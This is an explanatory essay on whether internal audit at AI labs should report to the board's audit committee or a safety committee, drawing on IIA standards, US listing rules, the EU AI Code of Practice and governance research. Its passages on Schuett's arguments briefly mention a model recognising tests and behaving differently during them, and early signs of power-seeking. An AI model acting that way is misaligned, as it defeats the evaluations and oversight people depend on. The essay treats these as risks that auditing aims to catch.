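# Audit committee or safety committee: which board committee should internal audit report to at AI labs?

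## What it means for internal audit to report to a board committee

Internal audit is a team inside a company that independently checks whether the company's governance, risk management and controls work, and reports the results to the board of directors. A control is any step the company takes to reduce a risk, such as requiring a second signature on large payments or forbidding a product's release before certain tests are done. Internal auditors gather evidence on whether the controls exist, whether people follow them and whether they achieve their purpose, but don't run the controls themselves. If the evidence falls short, the auditors write a finding, which describes the weakness, who is responsible for fixing it and by when. The professional term for the head of the team is chief audit executive, though job titles vary.

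Full boards rarely oversee internal audit directly. They usually delegate this to the audit committee, a small group of directors who mainly oversee financial reporting. Schuett (2023) describes the same arrangement in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, where he argues that companies building the most advanced AI models (AI labs) should set up internal audit teams. But some AI labs now also have a board committee for safety and security. If auditors check whether a lab followed its own safety rules before releasing a model, both committees have a reason to oversee that work. Reporting to a committee means that the committee approves the auditors' work, receives their findings and protects them from executives who dislike the results. These powers are separate, and a board does not have to give them all to the same committee.

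### What internal auditors check, and what other people check

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) divides the controls that auditors would examine at a lab into three levels: the model, the system around it and the company's governance. Examples include evaluations of a model's behavior and the arrangements for securing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

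Suppose a lab promises in its safety framework, its published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models, to run dangerous-capability tests before every release. The safety team designs and runs those tests and proposes safeguards. Outside model evaluators run their own tests and report on what the model can do. The external auditor, an accounting firm, gives an opinion on the company's financial statements and would not normally look at the tests. Internal audit checks whether the lab kept its promise, including whether the tests covered the version that shipped, whether someone with the authority to stop the release read the results, and whether there is a record of who waived any step and why.

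These jobs can produce different results. A model might pass every outside evaluation even though the lab's release process is badly run, and auditors might find no fault in a process that relies on a test that measures the wrong thing. The jobs also overlap, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* leaves the exact division of labor to future research. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, requires chief audit executives to coordinate with other providers of assurance (evidence-based statements on whether controls work) and to consider relying on their work. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) states that independence does not mean complete isolation. An internal auditor at a lab could reasonably accept an outside evaluator's test results and spend the time on what the lab did with them. Expertise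 is a constraint, since, as Schuett warns, the benefits of internal audit depend on whether the individual auditors can recognize an ineffective practice.

### The third line

The IIA explains internal audit's position with the Three Lines Model, which it revised on July 8, 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*. The first line is management, which owns the risks and operates the controls. The second line is specialists who advise, monitor and challenge the first. Internal audit is the third line and gives independent assurance on the whole arrangement. The Chartered IIA, the profession's body in Britain, specifies that this includes the second line as well as the first.

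Internal audit therefore examines the safety team, among other things. Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, counts safety as a second-line function, though he thinks the 2026 wording is so broad that it no longer separates the lines very well. His example is information security, which operates its own controls and also challenges other people's. A lab's safety team may also do both if it builds the safeguards that ship with a model and then helps judge whether the model is safe enough to ship.

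Whether a safety team belongs in the first line or the second matters little for the choice of committee. Both lines are inside the management structure and internal audit is outside it, as IIA-Australia's *CAE Roadblocks* (2026) shows in its version of the scheme. A safety team can be candid and expert and still work for the executives whose decisions it assesses.

The Three Lines Model doesn't specify which board committee internal audit should report to. According to Mims's summary, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (2026), it ties the auditors' independence to functional reporting to the board. The IIA presents the model as a set of principles for many kinds of organizations. While the revision was in draft, the Society for Corporate Governance, an association of corporate secretaries and governance lawyers, urged the IIA to allow this flexibility and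 not turn a description of roles into a required structure (*Comment Letter on IIA Stakeholder Review Draft*, 2026).

### Two reporting lines and nine powers

A chief audit executive normally reports to both the board and an executive. Functional reporting, to the board, covers the audit charter, plan, budget and findings, and the chief audit executive's appointment, appraisal and removal. Administrative reporting, to the executive, covers day-to-day matters such as expenses, office systems and leave. The Society for Corporate Governance says internal audit commonly reports substantively to the audit committee and administratively to a senior manager.

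Internal audit reports to the board because directors know little about the company at first hand. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) points out that non-executive directors work part-time and depend heavily on what executives tell them, so they need an independent ally inside the company. If executives also control internal audit, directors hear only the executives' account.

The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), its rules for the profession, assign most of the functional powers to the board. The middle column below gives the board's share. The right-hand column is mostly inference about what happens when an executive has the power instead.

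| Power | The board's share under the 2024 Standards | What the auditors lose if an executive holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Charter (the document that fixes the auditors' mandate, scope and reporting lines) | Approves it | The authority to look: an executive can write safety out of the scope |
| Audit plan (the list of audits for the coming period) | Approves it | The choice of subject: an awkward audit never makes the list, so nobody has to forbid it |
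| Budget | Approves it, along with the resource plan | The means: the audit stays on the list, but there is no money for people who understand the models |
| Appointment | Authorizes it, with input from management | A leader whom the audited executives did not handpick |
| Appraisal | Gives input to senior management | Protection against a bad review in return for a hard finding |
| Pay | Gives input to senior management | Protection against the same pressure through salary or bonus |
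| Removal | Authorizes it, with input from management | Job security at the moment of conflict |
| Private meetings | Meets the chief audit executive periodically without senior management | The chance to say what they would not say in front of the chief executive |
| Escalation | Sets the criteria and the process for bringing matters to the board | Control over which disagreements the directors learn about |

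Several of these losses appear in the Standards as examples of impaired independence. The IIA lists management pressure to suppress or change findings, restricted access to records and people, budget cuts that prevent the team from fulfilling its charter, and a chief audit executive with no direct contact with the board. Its guidance recommends at least one private meeting a year and treats quarterly meetings as leading practice. If the chief audit executive disagrees with senior management about an audit's scope or findings in a way that could hamper the auditors' work, the executive must give the board the facts so that the directors can decide whether to step in.

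Board oversight can be weak on the appraisal and pay of the head of internal audit. The board only has to give "input" on them, and the guidance on charters lists the performance review as an administrative matter, alongside expenses. The same list includes budgets, although the board must approve the budget. A company can therefore follow the Standards and still leave an executive with considerable influence over the person who audits that executive's work.

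The administrative reporting line can also create a conflict of interest on its own. The IIA gives the example of a chief audit executive who reports to the chief financial officer and audits the treasury department, which the same officer runs. An AI lab would have the same problem if its chief audit executive reported to the head of research or safety and audited that person's department. The recommended solution is to report administratively to the chief executive, whom the IIA explicitly excludes from its example of this conflict. This works less well where the chief executive personally decides when to release a model, because the auditors would then be auditing their own administrative boss. In such a company, the auditors' independence depends almost entirely on their reporting line to the board.

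### What the 2024 Standards mean by "the board"

Standard 7.1 covers organizational independence. The IIA defines independence as freedom from conditions that may impair internal audit's ability to do its work without bias. The chief audit executive must confirm this independence to the board at least once a year and disclose any incident that may have compromised it. The charter must record the reporting relationships "as determined by the board." If the company's governing structure does not support independence, the chief audit executive must document the limitation and any safeguards against it.

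The board is to set up a direct reporting relationship with the chief audit executive, authorize that person's appointment and removal, and make sure that management does not interfere with internal audit's scope, work or communication of results. The IIA calls these "essential conditions," but it cannot impose them on directors. If a board refuses one, the chief audit executive must explain the likely effect and discuss alternatives, and may conclude that the team cannot conform with the Standards. The IIA also acknowledges that not every organization has to have internal audit.

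All of this depends on who counts as the board. The IIA's 2024 glossary defines it as the "highest-level body charged with governance." Its examples include a company's directors and its audit committee, trustees, governors, elected or politically appointed officials, and "another body that has authority over the relevant governance functions." If an organization has more than one governing body, the term means the "body or bodies authorized" to give internal audit its authority, role and responsibilities.

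A committee other than the audit committee can probably receive the functional line. The list is illustrative, and its last item is open-ended. "Highest-level" can't distinguish an audit committee from a safety committee, because both get their powers from the full board. The previous edition was more explicit. The IIA's *Glossary Comparison* (2024) sets the two texts side by side, and the 2017 one allowed "board" to mean any committee to which the governing body had delegated certain functions, with the audit committee as the example. The new text lacks that sentence. Its open-ended last item makes it hard to read the change as a narrowing, even though the audit committee is now the only committee on the list. The deciding condition is the committee's authority, so a safety committee that can approve a plan and a budget fits the definition much better than one that can only make recommendations.

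It is less clear whether two committees can share the reporting line. The words "body or bodies" clearly allow more than one recipient. But the sentence begins with organizations that have several governing bodies, and the IIA's accompanying text refers to multinationals, public bodies with multiple boards, and multi-tiered structures. Two committees of a single board don't quite fit. One could treat each committee as an authorized body, or treat the full board as "the board" and the committees as its way of dividing the work. The second option looks safer because the full board then keeps whatever it has not clearly delegated. Either way, the charter has to record the arrangement, and if the structure departs from the glossary, the chief audit executive should explain how it is still consistent with the definition.

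So the Standards leave room for split reporting, in which internal audit reports to the audit committee for some work and to the safety committee for the rest. The audit plan can be divided into a financial part and a safety part, and findings can go to different committees. But the definition doesn't specify which committee should hold powers that can't be divided, such as appointing or dismissing the chief audit executive, or who decides when the two committees disagree. Companies listed on a stock exchange have less freedom than the Standards allow, because listing rules tie internal audit to the audit committee.

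### What the two committees normally do

An audit committee oversees the company's financial reporting and the controls behind it. It deals with the external auditor, including disputes between the auditor and management over the accounts, and it usually oversees internal audit. It consists mainly of non-executive directors, often with backgrounds in finance or accounting, and tends to schedule its work around the company's financial results. In principle, its work can also cover safety, since the IIA expects chief audit executives to seek the board's views on a wide range of non-financial risks, including cybersecurity and health and safety. In practice, the committee may have little time for these risks after dealing with the accounts.

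Safety committees vary more than audit committees in their names and powers. Some can block a decision, while others can only advise. Here the term means any board committee responsible for the safety and security of the company's products or operations. Such a committee typically reviews safety policies and serious incidents, questions the executives in charge, checks whether management has dealt with known hazards, and advises the full board. At an AI lab, its work would naturally cover the safety framework, test results for new models and the security of the model weights.

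Both committees have weaknesses in overseeing safety audits. Audit committee members are used to protecting auditors from management, but they may not understand why a finding about a skipped capability test is serious. Safety committee members are more likely to understand, but they may have no say over the auditor's budget or career, and if they approved the model's release, the finding is partly about their own decision.

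The reporting line on a company's organization chart reveals very little about who holds each power over safety audits. A safety committee might receive every safety finding while the audit committee controls the plan for what gets audited, and an executive might still write the chief audit executive's annual review.

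## Why stock exchange rules tie internal audit to the audit committee

US law on audit committees is largely a response to accounting fraud. Enron, an energy trading company, collapsed in late 2001 after hiding debts from its investors, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following year. Section 301 of the Act added section 10A(m) to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, put it into effect in April 2003 through Rule 10A-3 (Rosenthal, Nussbaum and Bartolino, 2003, *SEC Adopts Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*).

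The SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*, which adopted the rule, directs stock exchanges to prohibit the listing of any company that doesn't meet the audit committee requirements. An AI lab with no listed securities is therefore outside these rules and can divide the work among its committees as it likes.

Exchanges had audit committee rules before Enron. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) filed changes to its rules in September 1999, according to the SEC's *Amending Audit Committee Requirements of Listed Companies* (1999). Rule 10A-3 later set a federal minimum, and the SEC let exchanges set stricter rules, according to FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Requiring Listing Standards for Audit Committee Independence*. The NYSE did so for internal audit and Nasdaq didn't, so a listed company's freedom to choose which committee internal audit reports to depends on where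 it lists.

### What Rule 10A-3 reserves for the audit committee

The current text of *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires every audit committee member to be an independent director. Apart from their pay as directors, members can't accept consulting, advisory or other fees from the company or its subsidiaries, including fees paid to a spouse or minor child. They also can't be affiliates, meaning people who control the company or are under common control with it. A shareholder who holds no more than 10% of any class of voting shares and isn't an executive officer isn't treated as controlling the company.

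This is a test of money and control. A director who has invested alongside the chief executive for twenty years can pass it.

The rule makes the committee "directly responsible" for appointing, paying and overseeing the external auditor, and for settling disputes between the auditor and management. The committee must also set up procedures for complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing, including a confidential and anonymous channel for employees. An employee's report of a skipped capability test would fall outside this provision unless it also raised an accounting or auditing question. The committee can hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must pay for them.

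Rule 10A-3 does not mention internal audit. A company could comply with every paragraph and have no internal auditors at all.

### The NYSE: a second line, but not a transfer

Section 303A.07(c) of the NYSE's Listed Company Manual requires listed companies to have an internal audit function that gives management and the audit committee ongoing assessments of the company's risk management processes and internal controls. FindLaw's *SEC Expected to Approve Final NYSE Corporate Governance Listing Standards* (2003) lists this function among the main requirements that the exchange published in October 2003. A company may outsource internal audit, though not to the firm that audits its accounts, as Dunshee's *IPOs* (2026) reports from a recent NYSE filing.

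The exchange also prescribes part of the audit committee's charter. According to an SEC (2013) notice on section 303A.07, the charter must commit the committee to helping the board oversee the financial statements, legal compliance and the external auditor's qualifications and independence. Several provisions of the section also give the committee duties toward internal audit, according to the same notice. One of these duties is to monitor the internal audit team's performance, which the *Audit Committee Guide 2023* (2023) lists among the things lawmakers, regulators and exchanges expect of the committee.

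An NYSE company therefore can't move the whole functional line to a safety committee, because the audit committee has to receive the ongoing assessments of "risk management processes." That phrase isn't limited to accounting risks, and at an AI lab it would most naturally include the safety framework. If the board sent all safety audits to the safety committee and told the audit committee nothing about them, it would probably breach the rule, even if the audit committee received every financial audit. A regular summary might be enough, since the rule requires ongoing assessments, not every report.

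The board can add a second reporting line from internal audit to the safety committee. It could let the safety committee propose or approve the safety part of the audit plan, receive the findings in full and meet the chief audit executive in private. The safety committee could also lead the oversight of safety risk. Mondaq's *Audit Committee Oversight of Enterprise Risk Management* explains that the NYSE requires audit committees to discuss policies on risk assessment and risk management, but the full board or a separate risk committee can have primary oversight of risk.

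It is harder to say who must appoint and dismiss the chief audit executive. A duty to receive assessments and oversee internal audit's performance is not a power to hire or fire. On that reading, a board could comply while giving the appointment to the safety committee or requiring both committees to agree. But an audit committee that must answer for internal audit's performance would be in a weak position if it had no say over who leads the function. The cautious reading is that an NYSE company should leave the appointment with the audit committee or the full board.

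### How soon a newly listed company needs internal auditors

Since August 2013, the NYSE has given companies that list through an initial public offering, a carve-out or a spin-off one year to set up an internal audit function, according to Davis Polk's *NYSE IPO Companies Gain a Transition Period to Meet Internal Audit Requirements* (2013). In August 2026 the exchange proposed extending this to five years.

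The NYSE argues that newly public companies are already busy upgrading their accounting systems and hiring staff, and would build a better internal audit function if they had more time. It also argues that Sarbanes-Oxley protects investors in the meantime, because the Act requires management to assess internal controls, the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify the accounts, and external auditors at some companies to attest to the controls. This second argument barely applies to a lab's safety controls, because these protections concern financial reporting. None of them would reveal that a lab had released a model without running the tests it promised.

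The IIA's *Request for Extension of the Comment Period* (2026) objects that the filing contains no data on the number of companies affected, the cost of the one-year deadline or the consequences for investors. The IIA has a professional interest in more internal auditing, but its complaint about the evidence is fair, since the exchange relies on concerns from companies it doesn't name. *Letter Type A* (2026), a form letter that other opponents sent to the SEC, warns of five years without any independent oversight of internal controls. That is an exaggeration, because the audit committee and the external auditor would remain, although neither normally sends people into the company to test its non-financial controls.

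According to Goodwin's *NYSE Seeks to Extend Internal Audit Transition Period to Five Years* (2026), the SEC has 45 days after the proposal's publication in the Federal Register to act on it, or up to 90 days with an extension, which would move the deadline to mid-November 2026. If the SEC approves the change, a lab that lists on the NYSE could go five years without internal auditors for either committee to oversee.

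### Nasdaq: a free choice

Nasdaq doesn't require internal audit, though in February 2013 it proposed a requirement, Rule 5645, in nearly the same words as the NYSE's. The proposed rule would also have required the audit committee to meet periodically with the internal auditors, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Proposed Nasdaq Rule Would Require an Internal Audit Function* (2013).

WilmerHale's *NASDAQ Withdraws Internal Audit Proposal* reports that many of the comments on the proposal raised concerns about its impact, particularly on smaller companies. Nasdaq withdrew it, and the SEC issued its *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rule Change* (2013) on June 18. In a public statement quoted by Compliance Week, Nasdaq said it would revise the rule and resubmit it. Thirteen years later, Nasdaq still has no such requirement, and the NYSE cites this in support of its own five-year proposal. An opinion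 piece in Accounting Today (2026) interprets the NYSE's proposal partly as an attempt to compete for new listings.

The board of a company listed on Nasdaq is therefore free to give internal audit's functional reporting line to the audit committee, give it to a safety committee, split it, or have no internal audit function. This matters for Anthropic, which plans to list on Nasdaq.

Moving all of internal audit's reporting to a safety committee would still be awkward. Rule 10A-3 doesn't let the board reassign the audit committee's duties over the external auditor and accounting complaints. Management would also still have to assess the controls over financial reporting, and internal auditors are an obvious source of evidence on whether those controls work. The audit committee would depend on another committee for evidence it needs. Splitting the reporting between the two committees avoids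 this problem, because financial audits still go to the audit committee.

A Nasdaq company also has this choice only while it stays listed there. Under the NYSE's guidance on section 303A (NYSE, 2021), a company that transfers from another exchange has one year to meet any requirement that its old exchange didn't have. A Nasdaq company that had put internal audit under its safety committee would have to restore the audit committee's role in overseeing internal audit within a year of moving to the NYSE.

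### What a controlled company cannot escape

Founders of technology companies often keep shares with extra votes. If one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors, the exchanges treat the business as a controlled company and excuse it from some governance rules. According to SpaceX's preliminary prospectus, the *S-1/A* (2026), Nasdaq doesn't require a controlled company to have a majority of independent directors or fully independent committees for executive pay and for nominating directors.

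Controlled companies must still have an audit committee that meets Rule 10A-3, which does not exempt them. The committee must consist of independent directors, oversee the external auditor, handle accounting complaints, and have its own advisers and funding. On the NYSE, a controlled company must also follow the exchange's remaining governance standards, as Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook* explains, and those include the internal audit requirement.

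A company going public needs only one independent member on its audit committee when its registration takes effect, but it needs a majority within 90 days and a fully independent committee within a year. Some foreign companies can instead rely on a separate board of auditors under their home country's law.

No comparable rule protects a safety committee. The board can appoint executives or the controlling shareholder to it, or leave it empty. At a founder-controlled lab, the audit committee may be the only committee from which the law excludes executives. This is a good reason to be careful about moving the power to appoint and remove the chief audit executive elsewhere, even where Nasdaq would allow it. The protection is limited because the controlling shareholder can still elect most of the directors who choose the audit committee's members.

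SpaceX acquired the AI lab xAI in February 2026 and listed in June, as Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports. In describing the board, the prospectus listed only two planned committees, an audit committee and a combined compensation and nominating committee, and didn't assign AI risk to either. SpaceX's *Audit Committee Charter* (2026), which took effect the day before the listing, gives the audit committee oversight of AI risk.

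The same charter puts internal audit under the audit committee, although Nasdaq doesn't require the company to have an internal audit function. The committee meets the head of internal audit separately from time to time, but it only has to "review and discuss" the audit plan, resources and results. The IIA's Standards give the board the power to approve the plan and to appoint and remove the head of internal audit, but the charter doesn't expressly give the committee these powers. They may rest with the full board, which Musk chairs, or with management.

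### Financial expertise is mandatory and safety expertise is not

Under Section 407 of Sarbanes-Oxley, a company must tell investors whether its audit committee has at least one "audit committee financial expert" and, if it has none, explain why. The SEC defines this expert as someone who understands accounting principles, internal controls over financial reporting and the work of audit committees, and who has experience with financial statements.

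Nasdaq requires every audit committee member to be able to read and understand fundamental financial statements, and SpaceX's charter restates this rule. The charter also requires the committee to include a financial expert and bars anyone who has helped prepare the company's financial statements in the past three years.

Neither Rule 10A-3 nor these literacy tests require anyone on an audit committee, including its chair, to understand safety, even if the committee oversees AI risk. A leading expert on dangerous-capability tests would be ineligible to join if they couldn't read a balance sheet. The listing rules don't set an expertise test for safety committees either, though large banks face separate rules on their risk committees. Whether a safety committee understands safety better, as is usually assumed, therefore depends on whom the board appoints.

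Some audit committees will have technical members anyway. SpaceX's prospectus named two investors for its committee, Randy Glein and Steve Jurvetson. Glein, the expected chair and financial expert, is a former chief financial officer who started out as an aerospace systems engineer. Jurvetson designed chips at Hewlett-Packard. Roelof Botha, who joined the committee days after the listing, was PayPal's chief financial officer when Musk ran that company, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Picks Sequoia’s Roelof Botha to Board Days After IPO* (2026). These backgrounds are useful for questioning engineers, but none is in AI safety.

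An audit committee can make up for some of this with outside help. Rule 10A-3 lets it hire the advisers it considers necessary for its duties, not only lawyers and accountants, so it could pay independent model evaluators to explain a safety finding. A safety committee has the same right only if the board grants it.

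## What AI rules and AI governance research say about the committee

Stock exchange rules protect investors and don't mention AI. The European Union's AI Act does regulate AI but, as Schuett notes, contains no rules on internal audit. The accompanying code of practice covers both internal auditors and board committees, and it lets a lab choose the committee. Researchers have argued that AI labs should have internal auditors but have written little about which committee those auditors should report to.

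### Who follows the EU Code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, dates its release to July 10, 2025. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, but they may also prove compliance in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's duties are binding and took effect on August 2, 2025. According to the overview, the Commission can enforce them from August 2, 2026, for example by demanding information or recalling a model.

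The relevant chapter covers safety and security, and is reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. It applies only to companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk," which roughly means risk from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The independent experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Their examples of covered models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. CSET thinks the chapter may also shape what people expect of AI developers outside Europe.

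### How Commitment 8 divides the work

In the chapter's eighth commitment, signatories promise to define who is responsible for systemic risk, to give those people adequate resources and to promote a healthy risk culture. Measure 8.1 divides the responsibility into four jobs.

| Job | What it involves | Who holds it in the Code's model arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A specific board committee, such as a risk committee or audit committee, or one or more suitable independent bodies, such as councils or boards |
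| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or head of product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping and checking the owners, including by conducting risk assessments | At least one executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Telling the board, or another suitable independent body, whether the company's processes are adequate | A relevant party, such as a chief audit executive, a head of internal audit or a relevant sub-committee |

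The last three jobs closely match the three lines in the IIA's model. "Board" in the table stands for the Code's phrase "management body in its supervisory function." The drafters defined the term by function because company law differs between countries. One body can hold both the supervisory and the executive function, so the term also fits an American board that includes the chief executive.

The arrangement in the right-hand column is optional. A signatory must assign the four jobs across the levels of its organization in a way that suits its structure, and the list of levels includes internal and external assurance providers only "if available." But a signatory that adopts the whole arrangement, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have fulfilled the measure. That arrangement includes an internal audit function "or equivalent" to support whoever provides the assurance. A lab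 without internal auditors can therefore still comply, but it would have to defend its own way of dividing the work.

### Which committee fits the Code

The Code allows either committee to oversee systemic risk. It mentions a risk committee and an audit committee only as examples, and a safety committee that oversees a lab's risk processes does the same job as a risk committee.

It is less clear whether two committees can share the oversight. The model arrangement refers to "a specific committee," so giving cyberattack risks to a board's audit committee and biological weapons risks to its safety committee would fit the wording poorly. The Code also allows "one or multiple" independent bodies as an alternative, but its examples are councils and boards, not committees of the same board. The plural may help OpenAI, whose compliance document for the Code has to account for audit and safety committees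 on two different boards. Shared oversight with a clear written boundary might also be acceptable because the Code is meant to be interpreted in light of its purpose.

None of this prevents internal audit from reporting to both committees. A board could make the safety committee responsible for systemic risk and have the auditors report to it on that subject, and to the audit committee on the rest of their work.

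The Code also separates oversight from assurance. Assurance must go to the board or another suitable independent body, which need not be the committee that oversees systemic risk. A lab could therefore give oversight to its safety committee while its chief audit executive reports safety findings either to the audit committee, acting for the board, or to all the directors. Both arrangements appear compatible with Commitment 8. Under the first, the directors who supervise the safety framework might hear about its failures second-hand, unless the board also told the audit committee to share the findings with them.

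The drafters list "a relevant sub-committee" next to the chief audit executive among the parties that could provide assurance. This example is hard to interpret because the following sentence refers to "this individual," which doesn't fit a committee. A literal reading would let a lab nominate its safety committee as the provider of assurance. The committee that oversees risk management would then also tell the full board whether it works. A sub-committee without that oversight role would avoid this problem. The more sensible reading for a large lab is that the chief audit executive provides the assurance and a committee receives it.

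### What the Code leaves to the company

Commitment 8 covers few of the powers that make up functional reporting, mainly who receives assurance and, to some extent, funding. Under Measure 8.2, a signatory's management bodies must oversee the allocation of staff, funds, information and computing power to everyone with a role in managing systemic risk. But "management bodies" includes the executive side of the company, so this is weaker than the IIA's requirement that the board approve internal audit's budget. The commitment doesn't cover who approves the audit plan, who appoints, pays or removes the chief audit executive, or whether that person meets directors in private.

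The drafters were stricter about the independence of the second line than that of the third. The executive who monitors systemic risk must not also be responsible for research, product development or other business activities that may create it. The drafters set no matching rule for the chief audit executive and require only that internal assurance activities be "appropriate." A lab whose chief audit executive reported administratively to the head of research could probably comply with the literal text, despite the conflict of interest that the IIA warns about.

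Measure 8.3, on risk culture, offers some indirect protection. Its examples of a healthy culture include giving staff who assess systemic risk enough independence to reach an unbiased view, and not retaliating against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. But these are indicators of a healthy culture, not separate duties, and the second does little for an auditor who takes a finding to a board committee rather than a regulator.

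Outsiders may not learn which committee a lab has chosen. A signatory must describe in its safety framework how it allocates responsibilities, and must notify the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, of that framework. But it has to publish only a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### The 2023 expert survey

Researchers recommended both internal audit and board risk committees two years before the Code appeared. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts in spring 2023 how far they agreed with 50 statements about what leading AI labs should do. Fifty-one people from labs, universities and civil society replied. The researchers all worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization then based in Oxford. One of them, Markus Anderljung,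 later served as a vice-chair of one of the Code's working groups, so the survey and the Code are not entirely independent endorsements of the same ideas.

Of the 51 respondents, 44 (86.3%) agreed that labs should have an internal audit team, and three disagreed. The statement on a board risk committee was optional, and 30 of the 37 people who answered it (81.1%) agreed. Four others said they didn't know. Both agreement rates are close to the survey's average of 85.2% across all statements. On a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the risk committee scored 1.39 and internal audit 1.29. Pre-deployment risk assessment, the most popular practice, scored 1.90.

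Respondents from the labs rated the committee (1.61) above internal audit (1.12), while academics gave internal audit 1.73 and the committee 1.00. The groups were small, and Schuett and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between sectors on any single statement, so the data can't support the conclusion that people inside labs would rather have more directors overseeing them than more auditors.

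The survey didn't test how internal audit should relate to the board risk committee. The statement on internal audit required the team to be independent of senior management and to "report directly to the board of directors," without mentioning a committee. The risk committee statement described a permanent committee that oversees the lab's risk management, without mentioning auditors. A respondent could agree with both statements whether they wanted the auditors to report to the risk committee, the audit committee or the whole board. Respondents couldn't give reasons for their answers. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, and they left the details of each practice to later work.

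The researchers also suggested that future surveys include people from other safety-critical industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. This would matter for the choice of committee because companies in those industries have more experience than AI labs of overseeing safety at board level. In 2023, the researchers found no public sign that any leading lab had an internal audit team or a board risk committee.

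### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett gives fuller reasons in his own article, where he argues that a lab's safety tests can mislead. The lab may never test for a particular capability, or good test results may not carry over to the real world. The people who test a model during training are often its developers, who have an incentive to play down bad results. Most tests also measure only behavior, which would be a problem if a model could recognize a test and behave differently during it. Internal auditors could examine how the lab decides which tests to run and challenge biased readings of the results.

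Internal auditors could also check a lab's promises to pause. Several labs have committed to pause development or release if their safeguards are too weak for a model's capabilities. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the staff involved have a strong incentive to decide that the safeguards are good enough. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether people are taking the commitments seriously or treating them as a formality.

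His second argument is that a chief audit executive tells directors how far they can trust the chief risk officer's account of how large the risks are. He cites OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman and most of the directors who had done so then left, to show how much damage can follow when directors think an executive is withholding information. He does not claim that internal auditors would have changed the outcome.

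Schuett also proposes internal audit as a contact point for whistleblowers. In his example, an engineer believes that a model shows early signs of seeking power, and the research lead threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. Internal audit could take the concern to the board while keeping sensitive details inside the company. A listed company's audit committee must already have a confidential channel for accounting complaints, which could also handle such a report. But a safety committee would probably understand a concern about a model sooner. A lab that adopted this proposal would need to decide in advance which committee receives such reports, so that the engineer doesn't have to work it out during a dispute.

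### Why "typically" the audit committee

Schuett writes that internal audit reports to the board, "typically its audit committee." He is describing companies in general and cites 2009 research on internal audit. He doesn't argue that the audit committee is the best choice for an AI lab. When he wrote, he could find no lab with a board risk committee, so the alternative to an audit committee barely existed.

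Some of his other points are still relevant to the choice. He says that internal audit has traditionally focused on finance and that few people know both auditing and AI. He applies this to the auditors, but it is just as likely to be true of the directors who oversee them. Recruiting auditors with AI expertise solves only part of the problem if the directors they report to have none.

Schuett's discussion of delay suggests that the committee's meeting schedule matters too. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its risk assessment methods. Serious flaws would presumably have gone to the board and might have delayed the release by weeks or months. To handle such findings, directors need to be able to meet quickly and have the authority to act on a release. An audit committee that meets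 around the quarterly results may struggle to do this unless its charter allows for urgent meetings.

Schuett, however, warns against dividing up assurance too much. When auditors, compliance staff and outside evaluators all report separately, directors can receive too many reports and still miss something important. In his example, a board believes its safety framework is effective without knowing that the company never implemented parts of it. He therefore recommends shared terms and, where appropriate, combined reports. Split reporting makes this harder. If the safety committee hears that a release test was skipped and the audit committee hears that managers have been overriding controls in other departments, neither may notice that the same executives are responsible. Joint meetings or a shared summary would reduce this risk but take more of directors' time.

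### The four design choices

The most detailed guidance on setting up internal audit is *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, which Francesca Gomez and four colleagues at Arcadia Impact, a London organization, published in December 2025. They wrote it to help companies carry out Commitment 8 and organized it around four choices: what to audit, who audits, how often, and what information the auditors can access.

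A lab can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Gomez and colleagues favor an in-house chief audit executive who can bring in outside specialists. In-house auditors know the company and can work with secret material without taking it outside, but outsiders may doubt that they can judge their own employer impartially. An outside firm looks more independent, but the lab would have to share sensitive information with it, and the firm may want to sell the lab other services.

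Companies normally audit high-risk areas once a year. According to the paper, major model releases come about 110 days apart, so an annual audit of a release control would cover roughly one release in three unless the auditors also looked back at the others. Gomez and colleagues suggest more frequent audits for fast-changing risks, and quick reviews, lasting six to eight weeks, after unexpected events.

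The information ranges from organization charts and board minutes, through written procedures and staff interviews, to system logs and model weights. If auditors see only policies, they can confirm only what the company intends to do. They need interviews and incident records to find out what people actually do, and technical access to check whether automated safeguards work. But stolen weights could cause catastrophic harm, so the paper recommends measures such as time-limited access and monitored sessions.

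The choice of committee is not one of the four, but each eventually depends on directors' decisions about the audit plan, the budget or access. If the head of research refuses to show the auditors a set of logs, for example, the chief audit executive needs directors who will either support the auditors or explain why they won't.

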